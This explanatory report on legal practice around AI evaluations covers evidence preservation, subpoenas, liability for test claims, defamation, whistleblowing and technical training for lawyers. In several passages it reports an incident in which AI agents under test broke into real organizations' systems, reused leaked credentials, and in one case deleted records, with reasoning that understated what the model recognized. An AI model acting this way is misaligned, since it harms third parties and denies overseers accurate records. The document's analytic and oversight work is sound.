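- Transcripts of other runs in the same environment, including failed ones, which may show that the connection was open earlier.
- Network logs, configuration files, prompts and the agreed scope.
- The grader's scores, and any later changes to them.
- Staff messages about alerts, which help show who knew what and when.
- The exact version of the model.

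Evaluators can easily overlook the need to preserve the model's weights. Anthropic learned a lot about its models' behavior by restarting them from points in the original transcripts, and an expert witness may want to do the same. An evaluator usually doesn't have the weights, so it should ask the developer in writing to keep them. Prompts and outputs from generative AI tools may themselves be evidence that a company has to preserve, according to *Generative AI and the challenge of preserving privilege in discovery* (Lawler, Gary and McCarthy, 2025). If the evaluator used a model to read its transcripts, that could include the instructions it gave the model and the summaries the model produced.

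US federal courts expect reasonable steps to preserve records, not perfection. But under a US criminal statute, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison, even if the investigation has not begun. In England's main business courts, a company that knows it may become a party to a case must also take reasonable steps to preserve relevant documents.

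### Answering a subpoena

A subpoena is a legal order to produce evidence or testify. Federal agencies can issue similar demands, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent one to Anthropic in October 2026 asking for material on consumer protection, privacy and product safety. A confidentiality agreement does not excuse anyone from complying, but a court can limit what they must produce and who sees it. An evaluator that receives a subpoena in a US federal civil case can take these steps:

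1. **Confirm who issued it and whether it binds the evaluator.** A US subpoena may not bind a German company directly, and the GDPR restricts what the company can send voluntarily.
2. **Tell the developer at once, unless the law forbids it.** The developer can then object to the disclosure of its own secrets.
3. **Object in time.** An evaluator that is not a party to the case has 14 days to object in writing, or less if the subpoena sets an earlier date for compliance.
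4. **Negotiate the scope.** If a claimant asks for the transcripts of all 2,000 runs, the evaluator could offer those from day 9 and search the others for outside connections.
5. **Ask for a protective order.** The court can restrict secret material to the other side's outside lawyers and approved experts, and require them to read test questions on an offline computer.
6. **List what it withholds and why.** The parties can also ask the court to order that an accidental disclosure will not waive privilege.

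Redacting too much is also risky. California's attorney general, for example, alleged in his lawsuit that OpenAI had withheld information. If the material is illegal to possess or may be classified, the evaluator's lawyer should describe the problem to the court before anyone makes copies.

### Liability for statements about results

A developer can become liable for describing a test misleadingly, even if the test itself was careful. Suppose a model fails all 300 attempts at a cyberattack with its filters on, and the developer announces that "independent experts have confirmed that our model cannot carry out cyberattacks". The announcement is misleading because 300 failures don't justify the word "cannot", and because it doesn't mention that the filters were on.

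| Law and status | Who can act | What they must show about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 (US, in force) | FTC | No intent needed, if the statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on something important to them |
| Securities Act, section 11 (US, in force) | Investors who bought shares sold under a false registration statement | Nothing about the company's state of mind |
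| Securities Exchange Act, Rule 10b-5 (US, in force) | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| SB 53 (California, in force) | State attorney general | A materially false or misleading statement; a reasonable statement in good faith is exempt |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 1, 2027) | State attorney general | Much the same as in California |

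The FTC has already used section 5 against claims about AI testing. In December 2024, it accused IntelliVision, a facial-recognition company, of claiming without adequate evidence that its software was free of racial and gender bias. The company settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable testing.

SB 53's rule for all frontier developers covers only statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. But the law also forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. If the developer's framework commits it to outside testing with the filters off, the announcement in the example could violate this second rule. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

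The US Supreme Court held in 2015 that an opinion in a securities registration statement, even one worded as "we believe", can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. A warning can also mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Partly for this reason, a federal appeals court in 2021 let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over a privacy flaw that the company had discovered but not disclosed.

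### What Anthropic told investors about agents

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 to sell shares to the public. In it, the company warns of product-liability, negligence, consumer-protection and failure-to-warn claims over harm from its models, its agents or customers' use of them, according to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026). Anthropic says it is unsettled whether AI systems are products or services, which matters because strict product liability generally doesn't apply to services.

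In September, Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) described an earlier version of the prospectus, which warned of claims by customers and users over the actions of rogue agents. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reported that the company said the liability caps in its contracts might not be "enforceable or adequate". The company was also unsure when an agent's action can legally bind the person who deployed it. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them.

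The risk warnings in Anthropic's public filing mainly protect it from investors who might later say that it hid the risk. They are not admissions of liability, but someone harmed by an agent could cite them to show that the harm was foreseeable. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes, for example, the filing's warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". The filing also reports the four break-ins during testing as events that happened, which puts Anthropic in a better position than if it had called them a possibility.

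The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic could once talk about extreme risks with little consequence, and even helped its brand by doing so, but that such statements in a prospectus expose the company to liability. The company could be liable for understating a risk as well as for overstating it. If internal messages showed that managers thought a risk was much greater than the prospectus suggests, investors could use them as evidence. A 1995 federal law shields many corporate predictions from private lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings.

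### When the evaluator's report is wrong

Suppose a bug in the evaluator's grading program marks successful break-ins as failures. The evaluator reports that the model is poor at hacking, the developer releases it with weak safeguards, and people lose money. The developer can sue under its contract with the evaluator, subject to any liability cap. Other readers of the report have no contract, so they would usually have to claim negligent misrepresentation. In most US states, that means showing that the evaluator carelessly supplied false information in the course of its business, and that they justifiably relied on it and lost money.

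The hardest question is usually who was entitled to rely on the report. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold auditors liable for mere negligence to a lender they didn't know about. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". California's Supreme Court took a somewhat broader view in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), when investors in a failed computer company sued its auditor. The court held that auditors can owe a duty to people they know will receive the report and use it for a particular kind of transaction, but not to everyone who might foreseeably read it.

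English law is similar. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no duty to investors who used the accounts to decide whether to buy shares, because the audit served a different purpose.

Under these rules, a bank that finds the evaluator's report online and decides to use the model would probably lose a claim against the evaluator. Its claim would be much stronger if it had asked the evaluator for a copy and explained that it would rely on the report to choose a model. A statement that nobody should rely on the report helps protect the evaluator, though in England it may have to pass a reasonableness test.

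An evaluator can also be liable to investors under section 11 of the Securities Act if it agrees to be named in a developer's registration statement as the expert source of a report and the report is false. It has a defense if it can prove that it investigated reasonably and had good reason to believe what it wrote.

#### Certifiers and physical injury

Courts are more willing to protect strangers from physical injury than from financial loss. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman who slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. She alleged that the magazine had tested them carelessly or not at all. An English court held in 1998 that an inspector who approved a homemade aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured in a crash. By contrast, in 1995 the House of Lords rejected a claim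 against a ship inspector's organization over cargo lost when a ship sank.

The litigation over TÜV Rheinland shows how long such a dispute can last and how much courts can disagree. The German company had certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French manufacturer that secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, but that it must take all necessary steps if there is evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. The Court left the conditions for liability to national law.

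Germany's highest civil court then rejected that claimant's request for €40,000. The same year, a French court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay a provisional €3,000 to each of about 20,000 women, or €60 million in total. In a separate case, a Paris appeals court found in 2021 that the company had been negligent.

TÜV Rheinland issued its certificate under a legal system designed to protect patients, while most AI evaluations are voluntary and do not certify anything. Still, a court could easily apply the same reasoning about warning signs. An evaluator may rely on the developer's assurance that the filters were off, if it discloses that it is doing so. But if 14 of its 20 prompts then receive the same automated refusal, it has to ask why before repeating the assurance.

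### Defamation and unfavorable reports

An evaluator whose report is too harsh risks being sued by the developer for defamation, which means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, a well-known developer would probably count as a public figure and would then have to prove that the evaluator knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about its truth. The Supreme Court applied this standard to a product test in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). A magazine had written that instruments heard through Bose's loudspeakers seemed to wander "about the room". The description was inaccurate, but Bose lost because it had not shown that the magazine knew this or had serious doubts about the description.

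Evaluators face more risk in England, because the defendant normally has to prove the statement is true or establish another defense. But under the Defamation Act 2013, a company that sues must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss. The Act also protects honest opinions, reasonable publication on matters of public interest, and peer-reviewed articles in scientific journals if they were published without malice.

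Careful wording removes much of the risk of a defamation claim. An evaluator who writes "The developer lied about its filters" is making an accusation about the developer's state of mind and may be unable to prove it. It is safer to write "The developer told us the filters were off, but an automated refusal blocked 14 of our 20 prompts", which gives readers the evidence and leaves the conclusion to them. Showing the developer a draft also helps, because the developer can correct mistakes before publication. Even a true statement can break a confidentiality agreement, so an evaluator with a defense to defamation may still not be free to publish.

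### Who can blow the whistle

Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protection as one of the key ways to make AI development more transparent. The laws now in force leave some gaps for people who test models:

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, or violations of SB 53 |
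| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally, including an evaluator's | Suspected violations of law |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Employees of public companies and, in many cases, of their contractors | Securities violations and certain kinds of fraud |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors and contractors' staff | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act since August 2, 2026 |
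| Employment Rights Act 1996 (Great Britain) | Employees and some contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health or safety |

SB 53 doesn't cover an evaluator's staff, because they don't work for the developer. An evaluator's employee in California may have protection under section 1102.5. A state appeals court held in 2013 that this section covers reports of unlawful activity by third parties as well as by the employer. The section stops the evaluator from punishing its employee, but it doesn't stop the developer from ending its contract with the evaluator. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in 2025, would cover contractors as well as employees.

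A confidentiality agreement generally can't prevent someone from reporting to the authorities. An SEC rule forbids using or threatening to use such an agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. SB 53, the EU directive and British law also override agreements that would block the reports they protect.

These laws give much less protection to people who talk to journalists. The EU directive generally requires a report to the authorities first, unless there is an imminent danger to the public or a risk of retaliation. SB 53 doesn't mention the press. An evaluator's employee who posts a developer's transcripts online could therefore face a lawsuit, even if sending the same transcripts to the state attorney general would have been protected. The evaluator's contracts should state plainly that staff may report to authorities, so that staff don't need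 a lawyer to tell them.

### A sample results statement

Brundage and colleagues recommend that an audit report give its scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, and the conditions under which the findings remain valid. The statement below applies this recommendation to the hypothetical evaluation, with test results and redactions assumed for the first time here. The statement's claims protect the evaluator only if they are true.

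| Line in the statement | What it protects against |
|---|---|
| "We tested checkpoint 14 of the model for 21 days." | Someone applying the results to a later version |
| "We measured whether it could break into simulated company networks. We did not test its safeguards or any other danger." | Readers taking silence about the safeguards as approval |
| "The filters were off, but the model kept its safety training. We could read its reasoning but not the developer's internal test results." | A claim that the evaluator implied it had full access |
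| "The model completed 62 of 200 tasks at least once in 10 attempts. Failure on the others does not prove that it cannot do them." | A misleading claim about what the model can't do, and disputes over how the evaluator counted successes |
| "The developer told us that it had not trained the model on our questions. We had no way to verify this and saw no evidence against it." | A claim that the evaluator vouched for the assurance or ignored a warning sign |
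| "On day 9, an agent reached an outside company's server and copied records. We informed the company on day 12." | An allegation that the evaluator hid the incident. The line doesn't identify the victim or take a position on who was at fault. |
| "At the developer's request, we removed three passages about its security. They do not change our conclusions." | A claim that the redactions made the report misleading |
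| "The developer paid us $400,000, regardless of the results. It could correct factual errors but could not change our conclusions." | An accusation of a hidden conflict of interest |
| "These findings no longer apply if the developer changes the model. They do not certify that it is safe, and nobody should rely on them for an investment or purchase." | Negligence claims by strangers, and use of the report after it is out of date |

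## How lawyers learn the technical side

A lawyer who approves a results statement has to know whether each line matches what the testers did. That takes some technical knowledge, but far less than running the test. A lawyer new to the field can probably learn enough in about 30 hours to work alongside an engineer, and in about 60 hours to follow the research as well.

### Five technical points and the mistakes they prevent

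The developer usually supplies the model, while the evaluator may write the software that turns it into an agent and choose which passwords the agent gets. A lawyer who doesn't distinguish the model from the agent might draft an indemnity for "harm caused by the model". The parties could then argue over whether the indemnity covers a break-in that was possible only because the evaluator's software gave the agent a password it didn't need.

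A test environment can be isolated from some systems and connected to others. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its hacking tests had no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, yet the agents could reach the internet. A lawyer who tells an insurer that a test is "isolated", without asking what it is isolated from, could give the insurer grounds to contest the policy.

The written reasoning in a transcript may not explain why an agent acted as it did. After the incidents, Anthropic showed Claude Mythos 5 the outputs from its break-in one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The model classed 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the break-in, its written reasoning had clearly recognized such signs at only about 1% of steps. A defense lawyer who relied on that reasoning to argue that the model made an honest mistake would have to explain the difference.

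*What lawyers can do for AI safety* (2026), by a barrister with more than a decade in litigation, raises the idea of cross-examining models, but a model's answers after the fact aren't conclusive. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's answers depended on how the researchers asked. The model acknowledged possible real-world harm 13% of the time when asked ordinary questions, and 27% of the time when the researchers described the question as a private note. A lawyer can use such answers as experimental results, but shouldn't treat them as testimony.

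A lawyer who told a court that Mythos 5 had an 80% chance of attacking a real company would be misusing Anthropic's figure, which comes from a simulated task that could not be solved within its scope. Anthropic is also more confident in differences between test conditions than in absolute rates, because it relied heavily on AI graders and could not check all their work by hand.

A complaint alleging that Anthropic had tested "helpful-only" models would be wrong, because only the filters and monitoring were off. That mistake could damage the rest of the case. A better allegation would be that switching off the filters made it more important to check the connection.

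### The duty of technological competence

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of professional conduct, which bind lawyers only in states that adopt them. Rule 1.1, as published in Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.1 Competence*, requires the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation "reasonably necessary for the representation". In 2012, the ABA amended Comment 8 to the rule, advising lawyers to keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology". Forty states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico have adopted this duty, according to LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*.

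Comment 8 to Rule 1.1 concerns changes in "the law and its practice", so it fits a lawyer's own tools better than a client's technology. For a lawyer advising on an AI evaluation, the rule's main text matters more. If a claim depends on whether an agent could reach the internet, understanding the network settings is part of the preparation the case needs. Another comment allows a lawyer to take on work in a wholly new field after the necessary study.

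In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the ABA's ethics committee concluded that lawyers who use generative AI need not become experts in it, but must reasonably understand what their tools can and can't do, or get help from someone who does. The opinion is advisory. It applies directly to a lawyer who uses a chatbot to summarize transcripts, but only by analogy to one who advises on how to test the chatbot.

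California may add more specific guidance. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would require lawyers to exercise professional judgment about what they put into AI tools and what the tools produce. Under the proposals, exposing a client's confidential information to an AI tool could count as revealing it if this creates a substantial risk of improper use. A lawyer who pasted an unreleased model's transcript into a public chatbot might break that rule. The proposals are not in force, and the State Bar's *Public Comment* page lists a comment deadline of January 12, 2027.

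In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) requires solicitors to maintain their competence and keep their knowledge up to date. The SRA's *Understanding your continuing competence requirements* applies this to in-house solicitors with a practicing certificate, so it covers many who work for developers and evaluators. Under the SRA's *Statement of solicitor competence*, solicitors should be able to disclose when work is beyond them and know when to seek expert advice. The SRA has also proposed that solicitors keep an annual record of their learning.

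### When a lawyer may rely on an expert

A lawyer can rely on an engineer for technical facts and opinions, but remains responsible for the legal advice. The lawyer also has to know enough to choose the right engineer. Someone who trains models may know little about network security, and a person who set up an environment that failed has a reason to defend it.

A badly worded question can get a true but useless answer. If the lawyer asks whether the environment was isolated, an engineer may say yes, meaning only that it was separate from the developer's internal systems. The lawyer should ask which outside addresses the agent could reach, who tested this, and when. If the engineer says the settings "should have" blocked the internet, nobody has yet confirmed that they did.

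In the United States, privilege can cover a lawyer's conversations with an engineer whose help the lawyer needs to give legal advice. But an engineer hired to testify in a US federal civil case must usually give the other side a report listing the facts and data behind each opinion. In England, an expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to the party paying them. If a client can afford it, the lawyer should use one engineer for confidential advice and another for testimony.

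### Comparing the training routes

The most relevant short course is BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, which includes evaluations and red teaming. The nonprofit, which runs free online courses in small groups, designed it mainly for researchers and engineers but also recommends it to policy professionals who need deep technical grounding. A two-hour introductory course provides enough background for it. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* is open to people without technical training, but it is about where AI development is heading, so it would help less with reading a transcript.

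Universities tend to fit the technical basics into broader courses on AI law. A 2026 course at the University of Oxford began with a computer science primer for lawyers. UC Law SF's *LexLab Program Prepares Lawyers for the Frontlines of AI Policy and Practice* describes a week in which 20 instructors covered the technology along with intellectual property, privacy and risk.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organization, pays lawyers, law students and academics to work on legal questions about AI. LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships* require no previous experience with AI law but mainly provide legal training. On the Legal Frontiers track, fellows who want to do technical research must find their own technical supervisor. Applications for that track close on January 29, 2027, according to LawAI's *Summer Research Fellowship (Legal Frontiers)*.

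Joint events are shorter and more practical. AI-Plans' *AI Safety Law-a-Thon* paired lawyers with technical experts for a weekend in October 2025, in London and online. The teams prepared legal arguments and risk reports for three invented disputes. In one, a company that modified a developer's model is blamed for harm because an expert can't reproduce it in the original model.

That test can mislead. If the original model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, an expert who tries it 500 times has about a 61% chance of seeing no harmful answers (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). A lawyer who accepted that result as proof that the modification caused the harm could lose a case the client should have won.

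Engineers may be harder to recruit for such events than lawyers. According to the announcement *AI Safety Law-a-Thon*, more than 45 lawyers had signed up when the organizers still needed at least 40 technical participants. LawAI also holds an annual workshop for legal scholars and technologists. Its *Workshop on Law-Following AI 2026* was about designing agents that obey the law, and recordings of the talks are on YouTube.

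| Route | Time | Cost or pay | Technical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact technical course | 30 hours, over 6 days or 6 weeks | Free | A broad overview |
| University of Oxford course | 10 weeks in 2026 | A tuition fee | Basics, followed by regulation |
| LawAI summer fellowship | Full-time; 10 weeks in 2026 | For 2027, pays $2,000 a week on the US track or £1,000 on the EU track, with extra for relocation | Depends on the project |
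| Law-a-Thon | 2 days | Free for technical participants | Narrow, but close to real disputes |
| Job at an evaluator or government institute | Usually a year or more | A salary | Potentially the greatest |
| Pairing with an engineer | 10 hours, for example | $1,500 at $150 an hour | Limited to the case, but directly useful |

A job at an evaluator or government institute lets a lawyer see how tests go wrong and how developers respond, but it can restrict later work. Under ABA Model Rule 1.11, a former government lawyer generally can't represent a client in a matter they worked on personally and substantially for the government, unless the agency consents in writing. A confidentiality agreement with an evaluator may also prevent the lawyer from using what they learned there.

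For a lawyer who already has a case, pairing with an engineer is probably the best use of the first few hours, because the two can work on the client's own files. The lawyer should pay the engineer by the hour, since the ABA's rules generally forbid sharing legal fees with people who aren't lawyers.

No organizer appears to have published evidence of what lawyers learned from any of these routes. The Law-a-Thon's organizers planned for experts to give feedback on the teams' work, but there seem to be no published results. LawAI's *Winter Research Fellowship (US Law & Policy)* mentions that former fellows later took jobs at places such as the US Commerce Department, but that may reflect whom LawAI selected as much as what it taught them.

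The closest evidence comes from an earlier BlueDot course that was not specifically for lawyers. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) judged that participants had picked up knowledge very well, but that the course was only "okay" at teaching skills such as critical thinking. Most interviewees could recall the gist of the main techniques. Half the participants completed a project, and the organizers rated 56% of submitted projects as high quality. Jones worked for the organizer and called these judgments subjective, but they still suggest that a lawyer should combine a course with practice on real documents.

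### An exercise with Anthropic's incident report

Anthropic's account of July 30, 2026 is a good document to practice on because readers can check their answers against a longer assessment the company published later. The reader marks each statement as a fact, an inference or a legal conclusion, though many sentences mix them. A fact is something a record or witness could confirm directly. An inference goes beyond the records, and a legal conclusion applies a legal standard.

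The reader then writes questions for the engineers, preferably ones that ask for a record:

| Statement in the July account | Mark | Questions for the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| The malicious package "was downloaded and run on 15 real systems" | Fact | Which log shows 15? Could the package have run on a system that never reported back? Who owns each system? |
| "Claude believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation" | Inference, from the model's written reasoning | Which passages support this? What did the model do when it saw evidence against it? Does it act differently if you change that evidence? |
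| "Neither we nor our evaluation partner were aware of this misconfiguration" | Fact about Anthropic's staff, if it asked them all; inference about Irregular's | Who set up the network? Who could see its logs? Did any alert or message mention outside traffic? |
| Claude "gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three different organizations" | Fact that it gained access; legal conclusion that the access was unauthorized | Which systems did it enter, and with whose credentials? What barriers did it get past? Do the owners' logs match the transcript? |
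| Anthropic's usual safeguards "would have blocked the behaviors identified" | Inference about something that didn't happen | Did you run the transcripts through the safeguards? Which version? Would it have stopped the agent before the first break-in? |

The September assessment answers some of these questions. Anthropic withdrew the statement about what Claude believed and accepted that it should not have relied solely on the model's own words. The statement about safeguards was better supported. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents in the July account. A separate safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two.

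That finding may reassure Anthropic's customers, but it could also help someone suing the company for negligence, because Anthropic itself has identified a precaution that would have worked.

The word "unauthorized" needs similar care because it is the language of the hacking statutes. A company's own public statement is generally admissible against it in US courts, although a judge would still decide whether the access met the legal definition. The phrase "without the owners' permission" would have described the same events without the statutory language.

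In September, Anthropic said it believed that all 15 systems belonged to security vendors that install new packages in protected environments to check them for malware. This is an inference, and it affects the size of any claim, because a vendor whose protection worked may have lost almost nothing. However, one vendor's scanner leaked credentials that Mythos 5 then used to enter that vendor's database.

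The reader should also look for what is missing from the account, such as the records that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted. Every list of questions should therefore include whether the agent changed or deleted anything.

### A study plan of 60 hours

This plan puts the practical work before the long course, so a lawyer with an urgent case can stop after the first 30 hours and rely on an engineer for the rest.

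| Hours | Work | What the lawyer should be able to do afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Take BlueDot Impact's introductory course, AI Foundations | Explain how developers train a model and then train it further |
| 6 | Read a guide to agent evaluations and one full evaluation report | Identify the version tested, the state of the safeguards and the limits of the score |
| 6 | Do the exercise above, with 2 hours on the July account and 4 on the September assessment | Separate facts from inferences and write questions that ask for records |
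| 8 | Build and run a small capture-the-flag exercise with an engineer, on a network with no internet connection | Compare a transcript with the network logs and check that the environment is closed |
| 8 | Draft a scope clause, a list of access terms and an incident plan, with an engineer reviewing them for the last 2 hours | Write terms that an engineer can carry out and check |
| 30 | Take the technical AI safety course | Follow new research and notice when a case needs a different expert |

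At five hours a week, the first five rows take six weeks and the whole plan takes twelve. The engineer's 10 hours would cost $1,500 at the rate above, and everything else can be free. Thirty hours may be too few for the course, since Jones acknowledged that BlueDot had often underestimated how long technical reading takes.

In Opinion 512, the ABA's committee advised that lawyers generally can't bill a client for learning to use an AI tool that they will use regularly in their practice. By the same reasoning, lawyers shouldn't bill clients for general technical study, but they can normally bill for time spent understanding a particular client's test environment.

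The engineer can end the practical work by testing the lawyer with two records: a transcript in which the agent reports that it stayed inside the environment, and a network log that shows one connection to an outside address. If the lawyer misses the connection, an engineer should check the logs in the lawyer's first real case before anyone signs a statement about what the agent did.
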